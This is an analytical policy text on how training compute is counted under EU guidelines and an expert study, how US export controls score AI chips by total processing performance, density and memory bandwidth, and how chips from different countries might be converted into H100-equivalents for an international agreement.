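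The last reason is a weaker objection to the Commission's rule than it seems, because private data that a developer buys is still private, so the compute used to produce it would count. But the buyer would need the seller's compute records, which the seller may not have if it used a closed model through an online service. The Commission lets providers approximate when they lack precise information, if they explain how, but an honest buyer and a careless one could easily produce very different estimates.

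The Commission exempts public data because synthetic text on the open internet may be indistinguishable from everything else there. This makes sense for texts that a developer collects from the web without knowing their origin. But the exemption as worded also covers texts that the developer generated itself and then published, and the Commission's reason doesn't apply to those. The developer in the example could apparently lower its total from 10.9 to 7.9 × 10^25 by posting its training texts online.

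The Commission had input from the expert group when it wrote the guidelines, so the difference isn't an oversight. The study mainly aimed to define a measure that developers could apply consistently, while the Commission had to interpret an existing law. Recital 111 would not bind negotiators writing an agreement between states. They would have to choose between a total that reflects more of what makes a model capable and one that outsiders have a better chance of checking.

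### Teacher models and reward models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", which is usually larger. The European Commission and the expert study both leave out the compute used to train the teacher. One teacher can have many students, and adding its full total to each would count the same run repeatedly. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to work out how much of the teacher's training ends up in the student.

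When the teacher is run to write ordinary text for the student to learn from, that text is synthetic data, and the two rules again differ. A teacher can also provide soft labels, which are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Erben and colleagues count the compute for soft labels as part of the student's training, but they list distillation among the problems they haven't solved.

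Under either approach, the teacher's strength has little effect on the student's total. A student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has the same total whether its teacher was trained with 10^25 or 10^26, apart from the compute used to run the teacher. In June 2025, New York's legislators instead used a $5 million test for distilled models, which classified the student as a frontier model if the teacher was one, without adding the teacher's operations to the student's. At $1.80 per chip-hour and 35% utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the bill's main threshold. The test avoids the problem of how to count the teacher's compute, but an inspector has to find out which teacher the developer used.

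Auxiliary models help to train another model without becoming part of it. A reward model, for example, scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the compute used to train auxiliary models. Erben and colleagues also exclude it when the auxiliary model is finished and only gives scores or labels. But they count the training of both models when the two train each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one model learns to produce convincing fakes and the other learns to spot them.

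To show how much of this is traceable, Erben and colleagues went through the training of Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its developers used direct preference optimisation. They collected prompts and had outside models and an earlier version of Tülu answer them. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, and the developers paired more useful answers with less useful ones. The model then learned to favour the better answer in each pair, with the earlier version's probabilities as a reference point.

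Under the study's test, the compute for the training passes counts, as does the compute for the reference probabilities, which are useless for any other model. Together they come to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around 1/80,000 of the compute for the underlying model. The average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The compute for the outside models' answers and GPT-4o's grades doesn't count. Tülu's developers could hardly have reported that compute anyway, because some of it ran on other companies' machines.

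The study also treats the answers that Tülu itself wrote as reusable, since another developer could train on them. But the same kind of answer counts when a model produces it inside a reinforcement learning loop. A developer could therefore reduce its total by having the model write answers in bulk, saving the best ones and fine-tuning on them later. In the example, some of the 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning could go uncounted this way. Under the Commission's rule, that compute would still count if the developer kept the answers private.

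### Failed experiments

Developers run many experiments before and during a large training run. They test a new technique on a small scale, or start a branch of the training and abandon it. Neither European approach counts this compute. The Commission reasons that such work improves the model only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues compare it to earlier research, which helps later models without becoming part of any one of them.

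Which compute counts is less clear for synthetic data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, discarded samples count if the developer uses others from the same batch, but a failed experiment in generating data doesn't count if the developer discards the results. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 FLOP generating a million texts and finds nearly all of them poor. The full 10^25 FLOP counts if it trains on the best thousand, but none counts if it deletes them all. An auditor would therefore need to know whether the developer used any of the texts.

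### Merged weights and borrowed parts

A developer can combine the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. All the runs behind the combined model contribute to its abilities, so both European approaches add up their compute. Simply adding each model's total can count shared training more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with 10^25 FLOP each and averages them. Adding the full training compute of each version gives 15 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once, for a total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's text doesn't discuss shared bases, but its rule is easiest to read the same way.

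The approaches differ on models assembled from existing ones. The study describes a developer joining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute behind pre-existing weights counts when a developer integrates them, so the total is 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would use the largest single figure, 10^25, because they argue that combining existing models mostly exploits abilities those models already have. This tenfold difference is much larger than the one over synthetic data in the example.

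Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could let a developer hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They found no evidence that developers were doing this and suggest reconsidering the rule if it happens. That may be reasonable for a regulator who can revise its guidance, but it is riskier in an agreement between rivals, where a party could exploit the known gap and then refuse to consent to closing it.

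Developers can also leave the models separate and send each request to the one best suited to it. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the models' compute, because this routing doesn't change any model's parameters.

### Arithmetic that isn't floating-point

The AI Act's threshold covers only floating-point operations, while the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and SB 53 cover "integer or floating-point operations". Large models today mostly train with floating-point numbers, so the difference is small. It would grow if developers adopted designs such as BitNet, which stores each model weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. Read literally, the AI Act's definition would exclude many of these operations.

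Erben and colleagues suggest counting the operations that a model like BitNet actually performs. But they estimate that number by dividing the result of the usual formula by about 38, because ordinary 16-bit operations use about 38 times as much energy as BitNet's binary ones. A run that would normally total 10^26 FLOP then comes to 2.6 × 10^24, well below even the EU threshold. Using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, so this estimate is hard to reconcile with the principle, which the study shares with the Commission, that every operation counts the same whatever its precision.

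### Where one model ends

To apply any of these rules, an auditor must know which model the total belongs to. That was simple when developers trained a model, released it and started from scratch on the next one. Now they frequently update released models and may reuse one model's weights or outputs to build another.

Under the European Commission's definition, everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run, or that others develop from it on the provider's behalf, is the same model. The compute count continues after release, so the total can only go up.

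Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and updates it every month with another 2 × 10^23. The eleventh update takes the total to 1.02 × 10^25, and the developer has to notify the Commission. A competitor that trains a new model from scratch every six months, using 8 × 10^24 each time, never crosses the threshold, although it uses 1.6 × 10^25 in the same period. The first developer's model has a higher total because each update is added to the compute already used, but it may be no more capable than the competitor's latest model.

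A new pre-training run starts a new compute count only if the developer begins with fresh weights. If the developer initialises the new model with the old one's weights, the old compute carries over, so the total keeps growing for as long as the developer reuses weights.

It is harder to decide how much compute to count for smaller variants of a model. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, the guidelines mean that a distilled or quantised variant is assigned the compute of the original. That reading fits quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits and needs no new training run. For distillation, it conflicts with the annex, under which the teacher's training need not count. The two could be reconciled by counting the teacher's training only when a provider distils its own model, since the provider is then continuing to develop that model, whereas an outside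 company is making a new one. But the annex applies its exclusion even when the teacher and the model in question are the same, so the point remains unsettled.

Recital 111 refers to activities before deployment, so a provider could argue that updates after release don't count. The Commission could reply that each update is a new version, which the provider develops before deploying it. Many developers also train on conversations with users, and half of each conversation is non-public text that the model wrote. On a literal reading, the compute used to write that text would count as generating private synthetic data, and over the life of a popular service it could exceed the compute for all the training. The provider's best answer is that it ran the model to serve customers, and the recital covers only activities meant to enhance capabilities.

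Erben and colleagues' test has the same problem because it refers to the parameters of the "final" model. They warn that reasoning at length, self-play and synthetic data are making it harder to distinguish training a model from using it, and that continuous training makes the idea of a single training run ambiguous. California's duty to publish a report also covers substantially modified versions of existing frontier models, but the law gives no compute figure for "substantially". The developer decides whether a modification is large enough, though the attorney general may disagree.

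## How do export controls measure a chip?

Export controls measure a chip mainly by its theoretical peak speed, adjusted for the length of the numbers it calculates with. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the best-known rules, calls this score total processing performance (TPP). An exporter can calculate it from a data sheet before the buyer trains a model, so the disputes over synthetic data and distillation don't arise. But the Bureau has changed its tests repeatedly since October 2022, because several properties of a chip matter for AI and manufacturers kept finding ones that the current rule didn't limit.

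Most of the tests are in one entry of the American control list, 3A090. A company that wants to sell a listed chip to China needs a licence, and for the most powerful chips the Bureau's normal policy has been to refuse.

### Total processing performance

The formula is:

TPP = 2 × M × B

Total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × M × B, where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and B is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, and the formula doubles M because chip makers count these as two operations. The speeds on their data sheets already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the listed speed multiplied by the bit length.

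For the H100 in FP16, this gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In FP8 it gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the figure in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The two scores are almost identical because halving the bit length doubles the speed. In 32-bit arithmetic the H100 reaches only 67 trillion operations per second, for a score of 2,144, but the rule takes the highest score from any format. It also uses speeds without sparsity.

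TPP takes bit length into account, unlike a count of training compute. A developer who switches a run from FP16 to FP8 can reach 10^25 FLOP in as little as half the time, although the chips' TPP hasn't changed.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a theoretical maximum, so it doesn't reflect utilisation. It also ignores how fast the chip can read its memory and how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Most changes to the controls since 2022 have concerned these two properties.

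### Performance density

The other score is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, covers processing dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional designs used at about 16 nanometres and below. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

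A limit on TPP alone would encourage companies to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. A 200-square-millimetre chip with the H100's density would score about 3,900, below the current main limit of 4,800, and four of them would nearly match one H100. The smaller chip's density would still be 19.4, so a density limit would cover it.

### October 2022: speed and links between chips

In August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China. A general rule followed in October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by arguing that China was using advanced computing to modernise its military, including to speed up military decisions.

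The main control covered chips with a processing score of at least 4,800, which the Bureau calculated much like today's TPP, and a transfer rate to and from other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Developers split a large model across many chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links between them delay the whole run. Both thresholds were at or just below the A100's figures of 4,992 and 600 GB/s. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes a milder category for weaker chips, starting at 8 trillion operations per second with no adjustment for bit length.

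A chip had to meet both conditions to be controlled, so NVIDIA needed to avoid only one. It made the A800 and H800 for China, which were versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links and the same processing speed.

| NVIDIA chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
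| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The H800 was legal to sell to China without a licence, although its TPP was more than three times the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Slower links between chips slow training, but engineers can recover some of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

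### October 2023: density replaces link speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the old tests from entry 3A090 and put two simpler paragraphs in their place. Link speed no longer mattered. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, gave the new limits. Paragraph (a) covers a chip that has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

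Paragraph (b) covers somewhat weaker chips, with either

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

For many sales under paragraph (b), an exporter could notify the Bureau 25 days in advance and wait for its answer instead of applying for a full licence. The Bureau explained that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training AI models, which was true of the H800.

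The density condition in the 2,400 band has almost no effect on a chip with a single die. To keep the density below 1.6 at a TPP of 2,400, the die would have to be larger than 1,500 square millimetres, and the usual manufacturing equipment can't print one much larger than 850. A designer who wanted to avoid the controls therefore had to keep the TPP below 2,400 and, if it was 1,600 or more, the density below 3.2.

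NVIDIA's H20 runs at 148 trillion FP16 operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. The large die was necessary because, at the same speed, a 700-square-millimetre die would have had a density of 3.4, and the chip would have needed a licence or at least a notification. NVIDIA used the H100's design with most of its computing capacity switched off.

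NVIDIA planned two other chips for China at the same time. The L20 had a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, just under the 3.2 limit. The L2 had a TPP of 1,544, just under 1,600, where the density tests begin. The 4,800 limit also covered gaming cards. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 exceeded it with a TPP of about 5,285, and the Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, has a TPP of about 4,707.

### 2024 and 2025: memory

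The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP but higher memory bandwidth, which means it can read its memory faster. Bandwidth matters most when a model is answering users, because the chip has to read essentially all of a dense model's parameters from memory to produce each token. If the model occupies 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read it at most 57 times per second and an H100 at most 48 times, so the H20 could produce text faster for a single user. The H100 would still be far better for training or for serving many users together, where processing speed matters more.

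In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added a paragraph on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, to entry 3A090. The paragraph covers stacks that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of package, and companies had to comply by 31 December. Chinese firms that designed their own AI chips, including Huawei, had been buying such memory from South Korea. The paragraph didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could keep selling the H20.

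In April 2025 the government told NVIDIA in another letter that it needed a licence for the H20, and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. NVIDIA expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. The government didn't publish the limits, but in August Reuters reported that the memory bandwidth limit was 1,400 GB/s. The same report described a new NVIDIA chip for China, the RTX 6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. By then the administration had agreed to license the H20.

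### January 2025: transistors

Export limits on finished chips don't stop a Chinese company from designing its own chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. In 2024 researchers found a die made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, inside a Huawei AI processor, even though Huawei was under American sanctions. Another Chinese firm had apparently ordered the die.

A factory may not know what TPP its customer will claim for the finished product, but it knows how many transistors it is making. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) therefore told factories to presume that an advanced processor comes under paragraph (a) unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this was for a trusted packaging company to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100.

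Transistor count is a worse measure of performance than TPP because it includes circuits that do no arithmetic. But the company making the chip can estimate it from the die's area and the manufacturing process, without relying on the designer's data sheet.

### January 2026: a ceiling that lets chips through

The next rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), raised the limits. It ended the presumption of refusal for some chips exported from the United States to China and Macau. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

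The rule names two chips that qualify, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is well under both limits. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to the National Law Review, so the Bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. NVIDIA's newer B200 exceeds that limit, with a TPP of 36,000. The April 2025 letter had required a licence for a chip with a TPP of 2,368. Nine months later, the government was ready to consider licences for the H200, which has almost seven times that TPP.

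The Bureau defined memory bandwidth so that every connection to memory counts either toward it or toward interconnect bandwidth. The total includes memory packaged with the processor and separate memory chips, such as those in the RTX 6000D. It excludes memory that the processor reaches through its links to other chips, but only if the exporter already counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must also report interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, although the rule sets no limits on them.

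Two other conditions use these scores. The combined TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau can't exceed half the combined TPP of the units the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Because both totals cover the same product, this limits the number of units. After selling 400,000 H200s at home, NVIDIA could sell up to 200,000 to China and Macau. An independent laboratory must also confirm the specifications of every shipment, which it may do by testing a sample. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and do the testing there.

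This is better than relying on a data sheet because a third party measures the chip. But one government chooses who may measure it, and can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

### November 2026: from chips to data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. According to the National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened controls on sales to China, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau was already asking for public comments on access to rented computing when it revised the rules in October 2023 (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

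The Bureau of Industry and Security answered three years later with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This interim final rule took effect on 19 November 2026, before the agency had considered public comments. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau, China, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo.

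Aggregate TPP, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group:

Aggregate TPP = (N₁ × TPP₁) + (N₂ × TPP₂) + …

Each N is the number of chips of one type. Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives just under 758, so 758 H100s are enough to cross the threshold. A data centre using only B200s would need 334 of them, or five of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks. Combining 500 H100s with 120 B200s would also cross it, with a total of about 12.2 million.

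The threshold is far below what a developer needs for a large training run, and WilmerHale calls it notably low. In FP16, 12,000,000 TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, a cluster of that speed would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and take more than 14 months to reach Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have let a customer buy 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

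The test also measures speed, not total work, because the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to Chinese customers for a year stays below it, while one that rents them 1,500 for a week exceeds it, although its customers get only about a twenty-fourth as much computation.

All the covered customers at a data centre count together, and so do "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing one large cluster between two connected buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without any site crossing the threshold. It couldn't easily use those 7,000 chips for one training run, but it could use them to serve its own customers.

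An older provision, from 2023, uses a different test. It requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" based in one of the listed countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Bureau now reads this to include a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. A Chinese firm renting 5,000 H100s in a centre of 100,000 would be far below half but well over 12,000,000 TPP. One renting 400 of the 600 chips in a small centre would be over half but under 12,000,000 TPP.

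The Bureau also says that the older provision has always had this meaning, and it advises companies in violation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and that it supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed that bill.

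Chip sellers must find out whom their customers serve. If a data centre won't or can't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a violation. Data centres already supplying a significant amount of compute to the listed companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, since no chip leaves the country.

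ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, but warns that these numbers are illustrative. In April, using an older model, it put the overall share at more than a third. It also describes the exemption for recommender systems as a possible loophole, because a chip that ranks videos can also run a language model, and the Bureau would have to find out which it was doing. The Bureau couldn't use TPP to tell, because a chip's TPP is the same for both uses.

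### China's own measures

China has no known counterpart to TPP in its export controls. The nearest equivalent set limits by manufacturing technology, regardless of a chip's speed. In October 2025 the Ministry of Commerce announced case-by-case review of rare-earth exports for making processors at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with at least 256 layers. A month later it suspended the measure for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

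One Chinese standard does measure performance. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that China's economic planning agency was advising companies to use chips that met strict energy-efficiency requirements in new data centres, and that the H20 fell short. The H20 achieves about 0.37 trillion FP16 operations per second per watt, against 1.4 for the H100. NVIDIA had cut the chip's speed by 85% to satisfy the American rule, but its power rating fell by only about 43%, so complying with the American rule made it harder to meet the Chinese requirements.

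Otherwise, Chinese restrictions have depended on where a chip comes from. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Permission to buy the H200 hasn't led to many purchases. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be ...* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips.

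### Why the numbers keep moving

When one side writes a metric to block sales, sellers and buyers gain by finding what it leaves out. Slower links kept the A800 and H800 outside a rule that covered only chips with fast ones. The H20 stayed just within the processing limits and made up for some of the lost processing power with memory. When these redesigns were not enough, customers rented unmodified chips in another country.

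Regulators expected to keep revising the limits. In October 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) relayed press reports that officials planned updates at least once a year. That December, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip makers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". If the goal is to delay that work, limits that chip makers can design around can still partly succeed. A Chinese developer who bought H20s would have needed nearly seven to match one H100's peak speed, with extra cost, electricity and networking.

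This is a good defence of the controls, but it holds only if the regulator can change the rule quickly and on its own. The Bureau took a year to remove the link-speed test that the H800 had avoided, and about a year and a half to restrict the H20. The government used private letters in 2022 and 2025 because they work faster than published rules, and the November 2026 rule gives the Bureau a similar power over data-centre exports. When the Bureau allows exports, it relies increasingly on judgement, through case-by-case licences and customer checks.

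Revisions can also follow a change in policy rather than clever product design. In January 2026 the administration raised the limits because it had decided to allow some sales, and it chose numbers that fitted the chips it wanted to allow. A rival government asked to adopt TPP would have reason to worry about both kinds of revision. Anyone with a data sheet can do the arithmetic, but so far Washington alone has decided which properties count and how high the limits are.

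## Can chips and clusters from different countries be put on one scale?

Chips and clusters from different countries can be put on one scale once the parties agree which property of a chip to compare. The usual scale is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip as a number of NVIDIA H100s. The choice of property hardly matters for some chips, such as Google's TPU v7, which equals 2.2 to 2.4 H100e by every common specification. But Huawei's Ascend 910C ranges from about 0.4 to 1.6 H100e, so under a limit written in H100e, the same Chinese data centre could count as four times larger depending on the property chosen.

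### The H100-equivalent

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database compares chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second, without the help of sparsity, by the H100's figure. A TPU v7 performs 4,614 trillion such operations per second and an H100 1,979 trillion, so by this measure a million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI chose 8-bit operations because it understands that the major AI laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for both training and inference.

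Other researchers have chosen different measures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures clusters in 16-bit operations and estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an H100e as either 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 or a TPP (the export-control score) of 15,824. Epoch AI itself switches to TPP when it calculates performance per dollar.

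These usually all give the same ratio, because a chip runs about twice as fast when it works with half as many bits. The exceptions matter more to negotiators because they include some of the newest American chips and the main Chinese ones.

### Converting chips from three companies

The table converts four chips by dividing each specification by the H100's. NVIDIA's GB300 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

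| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The GB300 scores higher on TPP because NVIDIA gave it extra circuits for 4-bit numbers. It performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4, which is triple the FP8 rate instead of the usual double. TPP uses the format with the highest score, which gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. The FP8 score would be 40,000, and a developer who trains in FP8 gets no benefit from the difference.

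Scher and colleagues present their two definitions of an H100e as interchangeable, but they give different results for the GB300. A limit of 16 H100e would allow six GB300s by 16-bit speed but only four by TPP.

Huawei rates the Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 0.8 H100e. The chip supports 8-bit integers but not the 8-bit floating-point format (FP8) that developers can use for training on H100s. If one developer trains in FP8 on H100s and another trains in FP16 on Ascends, each Ascend contributes 0.4 times as many operations as an H100 (800 ÷ 1,979). The Ascend has more memory, with 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

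ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* rates the Ascend 910C much lower, as slightly worse than the H20 for training, although on paper the Ascend is more than five times as fast. Huawei's software and the H20's generous memory could explain part of the gap. ChinaTalk gives no measurements, so its ranking is weak evidence for a particular conversion rate, but it does show how far an informed observer's judgement can be from the data sheet. ChinaTalk puts production of the 910C at 300,000 to 600,000 chips in a year. At 0.8 H100e each, 600,000 chips would equal 480,000 H100s, or 240,000 at 0.4.

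### Measured performance

Measuring chips' performance on a real model should be fairer than comparing data sheets, but the result depends heavily on the test. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set quality. Two chips' times could be used to convert between them for that model, but companies choose whether to enter and how carefully to tune their software.

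For inference, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to the Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent is working through a long task. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in memory and about 1,000 new ones. A GB300 is worth eight H200s on this index, compared with about two and a half by peak 8-bit speed.

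The index also shows faster growth in the world's total stock than peak capacity does. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for this kind of inference grew 4.6 times. Blackwell chips had half of the peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of the inference capacity. A country that can't buy Blackwells would therefore look further behind on the inference index than on the usual scale.

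The index is a modelled estimate, and when Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the prediction. The index also leaves out the maturity of each chip's software, which a measurement should capture.

Comparisons between OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño, and NVIDIA's chips depend heavily on test conditions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* reports that Jalapeño delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times as much throughput per kilowatt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems on a public set of inference tests. OpenAI divided the results by each chip's rated power. The gap narrows if the comparison uses the electricity that each whole system draws per chip, or if the GB300 runs with a common technique for predicting several tokens at a time. Because Jalapeño doesn't train models, it would score zero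 on a training benchmark.

Under a treaty with a shared cap on computing capacity, each state would also have a reason to distort the tests so that its own chips score low. A state could run a benchmark with poor software, get a low conversion rate and improve the software afterwards. Peak speed is harder to manipulate because it depends on the circuits on the chip, although a manufacturer can disable some of them, as NVIDIA did for the H20. Using peak speed would suit the United States in a negotiation with China, since it may overstate the performance that Ascend users get. Chinese negotiators could reasonably argue that a cap should reflect what their chips achieve in practice.

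Publishing the conversion rates would partly solve this problem. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log the hours each type of chip runs and convert them to one unit, such as the H100e. The companies would then regularly disclose how they divide their compute among uses, along with the conversion rates. If the parties to an agreement also kept the original chip counts, either side could recalculate the totals on another scale.

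### Why model laws and chip rules treat bits differently

The EU's count of training compute gives every operation the same weight, while TPP multiplies by bit length. A law about models can ignore bit length because it has little effect on how well a finished model performs. But a chip rule that ignored it would double an H100's score if the exporter quoted the chip's 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

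The trouble starts when negotiators try to derive one kind of limit from the other. The training compute a cluster can produce is

C = (T × 10^12 ÷ b) × U × L

where T is the cluster's total TPP, b is the bit length that the developer uses, and U and L are again the utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. At 35% utilisation, the 758 H100s that reach the American remote-access limit of 12,000,000 TPP would need more than 14 months for 10^25 FLOP in FP16 but only about seven in FP8. A limit on TPP therefore doesn't imply any particular limit on training compute unless the parties also agree on an assumed bit length.

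Newer chips widen the range. About 200 GB300s also reach 12,000,000 TPP. At the same utilisation, they would need about 22 months to perform 10^25 operations in FP16, 11 months in FP8 and, if developers learned to train entirely in FP4, less than four months in that format. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that unrestricted exports of the H200, which has no FP4 mode, could shrink America's lead over China in computing power to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt FP4.

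To prevent disputes over precision, Scher and colleagues' rule for training runs counts either the actual number of operations or the FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations in FP8 is equivalent to 5 × 10^23 in FP16, so it counts as 10^24. A run of 5 × 10^23 operations in FP32 also counts as 10^24, its FP16 equivalent. Developers can't lower their total by changing format, and for runs in FP16 or below the result is the same as under the EU's count. But inspectors still need to know the format. If they know only how many H100s ran, and for how long, they can't tell whether the chips performed 10^24 operations or half that.

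### What counts as a cluster

Training compute is speed multiplied by time, so a limit on a cluster's speed can keep a developer from reaching a given total in a practical amount of time. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed limits that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. They have also disagreed about which chips belong to the same cluster.

Executive Order 14110 required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster in the United States to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, had network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. Machines could be linked indirectly, so if A connected to B and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster.

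An H100 runs at 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, so it takes about 101,000 of them to reach the order's threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. In FP8 it takes about 50,500, or about 25,000 at NVIDIA's listed speed, which assumes sparsity. The order didn't specify a format or exclude sparsity. xAI's 100,000 H100s in Memphis were 1% below the threshold in FP16 and almost twice the threshold in FP8 without sparsity. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* puts a typical site in Epoch AI's dataset of large clusters at around 100,000 H100 equivalents, so this ambiguity would affect ordinary large facilities today.

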